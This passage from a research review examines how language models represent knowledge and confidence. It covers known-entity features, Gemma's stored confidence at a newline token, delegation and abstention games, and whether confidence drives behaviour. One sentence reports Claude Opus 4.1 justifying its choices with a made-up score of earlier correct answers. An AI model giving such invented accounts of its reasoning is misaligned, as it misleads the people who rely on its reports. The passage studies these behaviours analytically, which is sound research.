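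| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral 7B, associated errors | Mistral 7B, unassociated errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

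Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Training a model to refuse had the same limit. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

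Some of this resemblance comes from the sorting method, which classes errors as associated if they depend on the name as much as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attention result expected. They also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and the associated errors again behaved like correct answers. Their claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall is reasonable, but hidden states don't reflect recall alone, since the best probe still separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama.

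A signal of this kind can have an impressive overall score. Suppose a detector identified all of Llama's unassociated errors and gave every other answer the same high confidence. It would rank each correct answer above 7,381 of the 8,787 errors and tie with the other 1,406:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{7381+\tfrac12\times1406}{8787}\approx0.92$$

If the model answered only when this detector gave high confidence, its accuracy would rise from 29% to 71%, but the detector could not distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones within that group.

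An ideal detector would help least with famous names. The study sorted subjects into three groups by Wikipedia views. In the least-viewed group, which held about a third of the subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. The detector's AUROC would fall from about 0.99 in the least-viewed group to 0.85 in the most-viewed group. People ask about famous subjects more often, so an average over a list of mostly obscure names would overstate how much the detector would help them.

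### Attempts to confirm the mechanism

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* later repeated the Batkin experiment in base Gemma, with a similar feature dictionary. The model initially gave "basketball" a 3.4% probability as Batkin's sport. Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised this to 12.5% and made basketball the top answer. At higher strengths, the output broke down. The result doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, though, because the boosted features probably include some for basketball itself.

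The same post looked for features shared by known names and found 106 that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of the invented names. Removing them lowered a correct prediction by 1.8%, while removing 535 random features lowered it by 7.0%. The post concludes that recognition is spread over thousands of features, but this goes further than the evidence. The two sets differ in size, and the test measured recall of an answer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals. The post also found no default refusal in the base model, which fits the idea that chat training adds it. Lindsey and colleagues likewise saw Claude guess when they left out the chat formatting.

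*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a sparse autoencoder to split a refusal direction into several features and found that only one of them had the causal effect. That feature promoted words that open a refusal, such as "As" and its Chinese equivalent, so changing it could change whether the model refuses without changing any estimate of what the model knows. The study found no comparable feature shared by wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer.

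A model that declines by default may have no shared feature for invented answers, because inventing an answer only requires switching off the refusal. Such a feature might also exist but have been missed by the dictionary. *HalluSAE* (2026) links single features to particular kinds of error, such as replacing one number or one name with another, but these features can exist without a general one.

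### Exposure and competence

A known-entity feature is model-specific in the sense that it depends on what a particular model learned. For example, a model trained a year later could recognize the song titles. But the feature may not distinguish one model from another, because models trained on similar text will mostly recognize the same names. Cheang and colleagues found that Wikipedia page views detected Llama's unassociated errors almost as well as its hidden states did, and detected Mistral's better than the hidden state at the name did. Anyone can look up page views, so most of that performance is available without access to either model.

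Ferrando and colleagues sorted names separately for each model, so researchers could take the names that Gemma knows and Llama doesn't, and the reverse, and check whether each model's feature tracks what that model knows. If both features tracked fame instead, they would respond the same way to both lists.

Even a feature that passed this test might measure how often the model has seen a name rather than how well it knows the associated facts. The Karpathy error suggests that exposure alone can suppress a refusal, much as showing people a cue in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing without improving their memory. Exposure is a good guide on average because frequent names usually come with many stored facts. To separate exposure from knowledge, researchers would need to control how often a model reads a name and which facts accompany it. They can do this with invented people, such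 as the diarists in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025).

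## How a stated confidence is computed after an answer

Known-entity features become active when a model reads a name, before it answers. If a user asks for its confidence after the answer, the model can also take that answer into account. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model from Google, their employer.

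When a model states its confidence in an answer, we can ask when it computed that confidence and what the confidence measures. The model might compute it only after reading the request for a confidence. Or it might evaluate each answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in its hidden states and retrieve it on request. The confidence might simply reflect the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, or it might reflect a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. These issues are separate, since the stored result could also be a summary of the log-probabilities.

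### A prompt with the request at the end

Gemma answered 7,858 TriviaQA questions and got 77.4% right. The researchers then gave Gemma each question and its answer in a new prompt and asked it to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing any reasoning. The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they were moderately informative about which answers were right.

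In a model like Gemma, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the text before it. In this prompt, a newline token (a line break) came between the answer and the request for a rating, so the state at the newline can't contain anything about the request. If changing that state changes the rating, Gemma must have stored something relevant before it processed the request. Gemma generates the first word of its rating phrase at the last token of the prompt, a colon.

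Kumaran and colleagues say that Gemma computes the stored confidence automatically while it answers. Their test does not quite establish this, because the prompt opens by introducing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier. This may prepare Gemma to examine the answer, which an ordinary chat would not do.

### Changing the state at the newline

The researchers first tried steering. They averaged Gemma's hidden states over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the second average from the first. All 50 answers were correct, so this direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones, though it may separate easy questions from obscure ones. Adding the direction at the newline raised Gemma's ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final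 colon also worked, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with Gemma storing its confidence at the newline and retrieving it later at the colon.

Steering shows that a state can influence the rating when an experimenter pushes it. To find out how much the newline's ordinary state contributes, the researchers used patching. They replaced the input for each answer token with an average over 100 other trials, so that Gemma could no longer tell which answer it was rating. On 200 answers that it had rated highly, its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer and measured how much of the lost confidence *c* came back:

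$$\text{recovery}=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{original}}-c_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Restoring the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the drop caused by the corruption. For example, if the corruption had cut a rating from 0.95 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.27.

A third intervention tested whether Gemma's stated confidence depends on the state at the newline. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the state at one position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removed information specific to the current answer. The table gives the results of all three interventions.

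| Position | Steering | Recovery from patching | Averaging out the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline after the answer | Strong effect, layers 21–25 | 24.3%, at layer 25 | Partly disrupted ratings, most at layer 25 |
| Final colon | Strong effect, layers 30–35 | Nearly complete, after layer 30 | Partly disrupted ratings, after layer 30 |
| Token just after the newline | None | −1.4%, at layer 25 | None |
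| Colon just before the answer | None | None | None |

The near-complete recovery at the final colon is expected because the model converts that state directly into the rating. The two control positions at the bottom of the table are more informative. A probe can also read Gemma's confidence from the token just after the newline, but changing the state there had no effect. So the results at the newline don't come merely from changing the state of a token near the answer.

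Gemma chooses the answer's first token at the colon before the answer. If the rating came straight from the state behind that choice, changing this state should have changed the rating, but it didn't. For longer answers, this control doesn't cover the states that produced the later tokens. Steering at the answer's last token did affect the rating, but the researchers set that result aside because that token also carries part of the answer's content. Steering at an earlier colon in the instructions, another control, had no effect, so colons in general don't control the rating.

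Interventions of this kind can push a model into states it never reaches by itself. Kumaran and colleagues say theirs stayed within natural variation, but their figures don't support this for the stronger steering. With it, states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.995 to the originals, while 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997. Steering the control token moved its state about as far without affecting the rating, which is better evidence against general disruption.

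### Swapping states between questions

The newline's state might contain the answer itself, with no separate record of confidence. To test this, the researchers copied the newline's state from one trial (the donor) into another trial matched for length (the recipient), leaving the recipient's question and answer in place. If the state held only the answer, the swap would disturb the recipient's rating about equally whether the donor's confidence had been high or low.

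Replacing the newline's state with the state from another trial moved the rating towards that trial's rating. States from low-confidence trials lowered high ratings, and states from high-confidence trials raised low ones, with the largest effects at layer 26. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect. The newline's state therefore contains something that sets the rating even when moved to a different question.

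The swapped state may still represent a property of the question. Suppose the donor trial asks about an obscure medieval bishop and the recipient trial asks for the capital of France. A state representing an obscure question could lower the recipient's rating just as much as one representing a failure to recall the answer. The researchers matched the trials for length but not for difficulty, so the swap can't distinguish these two explanations.

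### The route from the answer to the rating

To see how the information travels, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens. In the original prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of trials. Blocking its attention to the control token after the newline changed the rating about as often. The model therefore doesn't compute the rating at the colon by attending directly to the answer.

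Blocking the colon's attention to the newline also made no difference, which seems to contradict the idea that the colon retrieves a stored confidence from the newline. But the information could travel through the more than 100 tokens of instructions between them. The researchers therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed the rating in about 21% of trials, most strongly around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed the rating in about 20% of trials, most strongly around layers 22 to 28. This order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

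Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their experiments rule out computation on request, but the experiments rule out only one version of it, in which Gemma evaluates the answer at the final colon alone. When the researchers stopped every later token in the original prompt from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed, and 40% still changed when they let only the newline keep its access. Other tokens must therefore also attend to the answer directly, and some of them belong to the request, so Gemma could be evaluating the answer again as it processes the instructions. The researchers regard retrieval from the newline as the main path among several.

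### What the rating adds to token probabilities

Earlier research on confidence inside models concerned token probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron that adjust these probabilities near the end of the network. "Entropy neurons" add to the hidden state in directions that barely affect which token is most likely. When the model then rescales the state to a standard size, everything else in it shrinks and the probabilities become more even. "Token frequency neurons" move the probabilities towards or away from each token's frequency in general text. Both kinds change how strongly a model favours its next token, but they don't evaluate a finished answer.

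To find out whether stated confidence merely reports such probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in Gemma's ratings each source could explain. They fitted one linear formula to the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and another to those log-probabilities together with the newline's hidden state. The difference is the share that only the hidden state explains:

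$$R^2_{\text{unique}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

The mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, along with the values for the first and last tokens, explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. The newline's state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. Part of the remaining variation probably depends on the prompt, since the ratings correlated at only 0.63 with those Gemma gave the same answers when the instructions came before the question.

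A linear formula may understate the role of the log-probabilities if their relation to the ratings is curved. The log-probabilities also depend on wording, so a rating that didn't depend on wording would differ from them for that reason alone. Even so, 10% is low enough that the ratings are unlikely to be a simple readout of the log-probabilities.

The further evaluation did not make the ratings more accurate. The mean log-probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues call the evaluation "richer" because it explains variation in the ratings that the log-probabilities don't explain, but that variation could include errors and habits as well as insight.

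### How a system can doubt its own choice

Decision neuroscience distinguishes between confidence that comes from the evidence behind a choice and confidence that comes from a partly separate evaluation. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call these first-order and second-order confidence. They consider someone who must say whether a pattern is moving left or right. Write *d* = 1 for right and −1 for left, and suppose that the person's evidence *X* varies around *d* with variance σ². The person answers "right" if *X* is positive and "left" otherwise. A first-order system calculates its confidence from the same *X*:

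$$z=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

If a person chooses between two directions and computes their confidence from the same evidence, that confidence can't fall below 0.5, because they would have chosen the other direction if the evidence had favoured it. They can therefore be unsure of their choice but can never conclude that it was probably wrong.

New evidence after the choice removes this limit. With σ² = 1, evidence of 0.3 leads the person to answer "right" with a confidence of 0.65. A further reading of −1 brings the total to −0.7 and lowers the probability that "right" was correct to 0.20, so the person detects a likely error. In Fleming and Daw's full second-order model, the later signal can be partly independent of the first and have its own noise. The system uses this signal and its observation of its own choice to infer how likely the choice is to be correct. If the two signals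 are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors. Yeung and Summerfield conclude in *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) that people's confidence and error detection both rely on processing that continues after a decision.

Kumaran and colleagues treat token log-probabilities as the first-order signal in a language model and the evaluation at the newline as the second-order one. A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), argues that a first-order model could not conclude it had made an error, because it always chooses the answer it considers most likely. This holds for a choice between two options but not for open questions. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" and "Melbourne" 0.3 each could calculate from these probabilities alone that its answer is probably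 wrong, though it could not prefer one of the others. Low confidence in an open answer therefore does not prove that there is a second-order signal, and the evidence for one has to come from the experiments.

### Errors that Gemma rejects

In the follow-up, Gemma was shown its own answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions and replied "Y" or "N" to whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, log-probabilities barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.53. Its stated confidence reached 0.70, and a probe of Gemma's internal state at the newline before the verification request reached 0.96, so the verdict was largely determined before the request appeared.

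These scores measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often mistaken. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Similarly, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* later found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by an answer than of whether the answer is right.

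Gemma then answered each question again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Among the 856 wrong answers it changed, the newline probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.52. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the newline's state reflects whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. The effect is small, and some of the corrections may come from reasoning instead of the stored evaluation, because the second answers often included some reasoning and the first answers were not allowed to.

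The follow-up also repeated the patching experiment. After the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the newline's state at layer 30 recovered 74% of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, far more than the 24.3% recovery of stated confidence in the first study. But averaging out the newline's state alone did not reduce this ability, so Gemma can do without it. The answer's last token seems to carry much of the same information, because averaging out both states reduced the ability more in some middle layers than averaging out the last token alone.

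### Other models and tasks

Most of the original results held in further tests. Qwen 2.5 7B also stored its confidence at the newline, although steering affected it less. Gemma showed the same pattern when it gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The pattern also held on mathematics problems from BigMath, of which Gemma solved 40.2%, and on questions from MMLU, of which it answered 76.8% correctly. On MMLU, where most of its ratings were high, swapping states mainly raised low ratings and did little to lower high ones.

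Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at the newline, but averaging out the newline's state had no effect on the ratings. This may be because the reasoning text also carried information about the coming rating. Probes found that this information built up through the text, reaching about the same level at its last token as at the newline. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so there was little variation in confidence to explain.

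All of these tests used fixed wordings for the request. Kumaran and colleagues didn't check whether rewording the request slightly, or telling the model to sound uncertain, would change the stored state or only the phrase the model produces from it.

### An evaluation that works on anyone's answer

A stored evaluation of an answer is not necessarily self-knowledge. In the follow-up, the researchers also showed Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o and labelled as a candidate's. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those related to the question but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set of questions. This doesn't establish that Gemma favours its own work, because its wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's cover every question in the set, including the many whose answers Gemma knew.

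The evaluation therefore checks whether an answer fits a question, regardless of whether Gemma wrote the answer. As with P(True), another model could run the same check, and a stronger one may do it better, as in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Fleming and Daw's theory allows for this, since they describe second-order confidence as computationally equivalent to judging another person's performance. The result still depends on what the model has stored, because Gemma can reject "Sydney" only if it has some information that counts against that answer.

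Kumaran and colleagues offer one argument that the evaluation goes beyond question difficulty. For each question, they sampled 20 answers from Gemma and used the share that were right as an estimate of P(IK). They then trained one probe to predict this share and another to predict Gemma's verdict on its answer. The two sets of weights were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.007, and the researchers concluded that the verdict isn't a proxy for difficulty. But the correlation between two probes' outputs also depends on Σ, the covariance of the hidden states:

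$$\mathrm{corr}=\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2)}}$$

Weights at right angles can give strongly correlated outputs unless the numbers in the hidden state vary independently and by equal amounts. A second analysis is more convincing. Adding the newline probe to P(IK), stated confidence, the verdict and the log-probability raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether Gemma would change its answer. The newline's state thus contains information about the particular answer, beyond Gemma's success rate on the question. Another model that read the same answer might have that information too.

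Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, are more pessimistic about what stated confidence reflects. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They replaced a model's wrong answers with the correct ones and kept the cases in which this sharply reduced its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. In these cases, they found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that raise the stated confidence.

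Zhao and colleagues then tried other replacements in Qwen. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had said "architect" instead of the correct answer, "politician". Besides the correct answer, the researchers substituted a plausible wrong one, "priest", and an unrelated one, "board game". Across all the questions, the preference for high numbers fell by an average of 8.50 with the correct answer, 7.71 with a plausible wrong one and 8.68 with an unrelated one. The plausible wrong answers also led to the same ten leading components as the correct ones. The researchers conclude that these components make the model confident in what it said, whether or not it is true.

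They kept only cases in which the correct answer lowered Qwen's confidence, which limits this conclusion. An analysis of cases in which the correct answer raised it identified a different set of components, with none of the same ones in the top ten. So Qwen also has a route by which a correct answer can raise its confidence. Gemma is about nine times larger and rejects most wrong answers written by others, so its evaluation may be more sensitive to the truth.

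Comparing two models at the newline could show whether the stored evaluation is specific to the model. Researchers could have Llama read Gemma's answers, train a probe on each model's newline state to predict which answers are right, and compare the probes on questions that only one of the models can answer. Kumaran and colleagues did not run this comparison in either study.

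## Whether confidence guides a model's choices

Gemma's stored evaluation affects the confidence it reports, but a model could report low confidence and then act as if it were certain. Animals can't report confidence, so researchers study their uncertainty through their choices. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes an experiment in which a rodent smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. Any reward comes after a delay of varying length, and the animal can wait for it or leave and start a new trial. Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice was right, so an animal that uses its own uncertainty should leave more often after a mistake.

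Ackerman argues that language models need tests of this kind because they are trained on so much human introspection. A model can draw on that text to describe its own uncertainty convincingly without any self-examination. These tests instead give the model a choice where it does better only by using its uncertainty, so it doesn't have to describe it.

### Answering or handing over

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, a model either answers a hard question or hands it to a teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt begins with 50 other questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is.

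Suppose that model A from the earlier example, which gets 60 of its 100 questions right, has a teammate with a 60% chance of getting each question right. The team averages 60 right answers whether A always answers or always delegates. If A delegates exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong, the teammate gets an average of 24 right, which raises the team's average to 84. If A goes only by difficulty and delegates the medium and hard questions, the team averages 76. A can therefore raise the team's score through self-knowledge, but also by noticing that a question looks hard.

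Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each in a short-answer and a multiple-choice version. He had recorded beforehand which questions each model got right. To separate self-knowledge from public cues, he calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related once a third has been accounted for. With a single control *z*, the partial correlation between the decision *x* and correctness *y* is:

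$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

He controlled for the public cues described earlier, such as topic, length and how hard people find the question, and for the proportion of characters that weren't letters.

Many models were significantly more likely to answer questions they had previously got right, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, so correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation in decisions that remained after accounting for the controls. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better, although the trend narrowly missed significance on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

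Correctness is a demanding standard here, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer and act sensibly on that confidence. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's original answer probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when several options share it. On the multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision was nearly 0.5 for the best model. So the choices followed the models' uncertainty more closely than they followed the truth.

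Most models still played badly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had answered everything correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices with a made-up score. It claimed to have got 11 of the 50 earlier questions right when it delegated, and 32 when it decided to answer. Such explanations illustrate why Ackerman preferred to measure the choices.

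### Cues that the controls miss

Ackerman's controls remove only the part of difficulty that they measure. Suppose that a model's decision and its success both depend on how hard a question is for language models, with a correlation of 0.6 each, and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate at 0.36 with each other. If the control correlates at only 0.5 with the real difficulty, it will correlate at 0.3 with both the decision and success, and the partial correlation will be:

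$$\frac{0.36-0.3\times0.3}{1-0.3^2}\approx0.30$$

With these invented numbers, a model with no self-knowledge matches Ackerman's highest result for correctness. The problem is realistic. His difficulty measures reflect how hard questions are for people, and Li and colleagues found that models' estimates of what students find hard match the students' results poorly. Moran and Whiting's work suggests that models share a difficulty scale of their own, which human ratings could easily miss. Other models' results on the same questions would have been a better control for difficulty.

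The models used public cues, often badly. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were also associated with higher accuracy, so in those cases the models were delegating questions they were relatively good at. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on such questions. Together, the cues often influenced delegation as strongly as entropy or correctness did.

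Some of Ackerman's other results support self-monitoring. When he asked the models directly how confident they were, their ratings mostly followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did. The game therefore seems to reduce the models' reliance on surface cues, though it doesn't eliminate it. He also notes that some models may have learned in training which kinds of question they are bad at, but thinks this is less likely for obscure facts.

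Another objection is that a model may make this choice without assessing its confidence. In the main game, it produces either an answer or a letter that means "delegate". If "B" has a high probability as the answer, the model may produce it simply because it is more probable than the delegation letter. Ackerman tested some of the more successful models in a version where they first chose only between answering and delegating, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained, so competition between possible outputs explains at most part of it.

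### A second chance at the same question

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. Ackerman showed models a question from the earlier test, told them, sometimes falsely, that their previous answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. He did not show them their previous answer, so to succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

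Models also change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the previous response had been "lost in transmission", and compared the rates of change *c*:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{c_{\text{told wrong}}-c_{\text{neutral}}}{1-c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after being told it was wrong would have a lift of 0.5, which is about what the best models achieved.

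Ackerman considered three other explanations for a lift: choosing at random, choosing implausible options and adding noise. Random choice doesn't explain it, because the models with a lift did better than chance on questions they had previously got wrong. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of the three could explain. When these models changed their answer, they tended to pick their original second choice, and their answers didn't become noisier.

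He doesn't rule out that the model simply avoids the most tempting answer, which is reasonable whenever it is told that someone answered wrongly. A model that knows "Sydney" is the usual mistake about Australia's capital can avoid it without predicting its own behaviour, and the most tempting option for models in general will often be its own first choice. To test this, researchers could tell the model that a different model's answer was wrong. If it changed its answers just as often, the lift would not be evidence of self-prediction.

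Models also changed their answers more when their original uncertainty was high, whereas a model that simulated itself should find it easiest to identify, and so avoid, an answer it had been confident in. Perhaps the models sometimes identified the original answer but did not accept that it was wrong. Even a modest ability would be new, because Ackerman did not train his models to predict their own responses, as Binder and colleagues had. The set of models that succeeded differed from that in the Delegate Game, which suggests that anticipating an answer and judging one's chance of being right are separate abilities.

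### A threshold for declining

Both games rely on correlations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), Dharshan Kumaran and four co-authors tried to change models' confidence directly. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each.

In the first phase, models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, which they had rescaled on other questions to match accuracy, and asked for a stated confidence in a separate prompt. In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. The researchers then modelled the chance of abstaining from the first-phase confidence *C* and the question's difficulty *D*:

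$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}},\qquad T_{50}=-\frac{\beta_0+\beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

The threshold *T*<sub>50</sub> is the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. The models had received no threshold to follow, so *T*<sub>50</sub> describes their default behavior.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share of questions it declined | Accuracy on the rest | Fitted threshold |
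|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | about 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | about 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | about 38% |

The study reports 60.5% accuracy for Gemma on the rest, but the accuracy calculated from its reported shares of right and wrong answers is 57.1%. The threshold for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because the published coefficients for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) give 56%.

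Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than difficulty did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when choosing which questions to decline. Declining more than half of them raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for its rescaled probabilities. If that held for these questions, keeping only the 43% of answers with the highest probabilities would have given an accuracy of at least 81%.

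This study measured a question's difficulty by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled. For the other models, this shows how hard another language model finds each question, which Ackerman's controls lacked. Gemma's and DeepSeek's confidence still predicted their abstentions after the study controlled for this measure. One model's success rate is an imperfect measure of difficulty for all of them, but the result makes it less likely that public cues fully explain the link between confidence and abstention.

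### Steering a model towards abstaining

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma using 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for other questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as it answered questions it would otherwise have declined.

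The experiment shows that something in these layers controls whether Gemma answers. It is less clear that this is confidence, because the researchers chose the two groups by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining. The groups did differ in the average probability of the chosen option (0.64 versus 0.29), but the direction could also encode a tendency to pick the fifth option regardless of confidence.

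The researchers attribute 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options and 26.2% to a change in the rule for when to abstain. This analysis can't settle the matter either, because Gemma always picks the most probable option and so abstains exactly when that is the fifth option. Shifting probability from the fifth option to the best real one is therefore almost the same as deciding to answer, and such a shift would explain much of the effect whatever the steering had changed.

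In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's first-phase confidence and the threshold had about equally strong effects on whether it abstained. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold rose above its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Gemma can evidently apply a threshold, but only with suitable wording.

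Other work finds much less control of this kind. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that several leading models adjusted neither their stated confidence nor how often they abstained. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was large enough that they should have abstained often. In that test, as under Goldberg's scoring scheme, a model has to work out from the penalty how confident it should be before answering. A model might be able to compare its confidence with a given threshold but fail to work out the threshold or apply it unprompted. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute overconfident answers partly to scoring that rewards answering over admitting uncertainty, and study whether announcing a different reward scheme in the prompt helps.

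### Confidence as commitment

In *Causal Evidence*, stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the rescaled probabilities, although it predicted correctness less well than they did. Kumaran followed this up in June 2026 with *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, in a prompt that didn't mention abstention. A later prompt showed the model its answer again, and it chose either to commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or to abstain. The options were now "A" for commit and "B" for abstain, so the option to abstain no longer had to compete directly with a strong answer.

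Kumaran compared how well each confidence signal predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The table covers four models that answered questions from both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without written reasoning. Stated confidence is the confidence a model expressed as a phrase. For the last two rows, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict one signal from the other and kept the part the line did not predict.

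| | Stated confidence | Rescaled log-probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC for correctness, range | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Gap Δ, median | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Remainder's AUROC for correctness, median | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Remainder's AUROC for abstention, median | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The model's stated confidence was better at predicting whether it would withdraw an answer than whether the answer was right. Log-probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and predicted withdrawal about as well. After the part it shared with log-probabilities was removed, stated confidence still predicted which answers the model would withdraw, but it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

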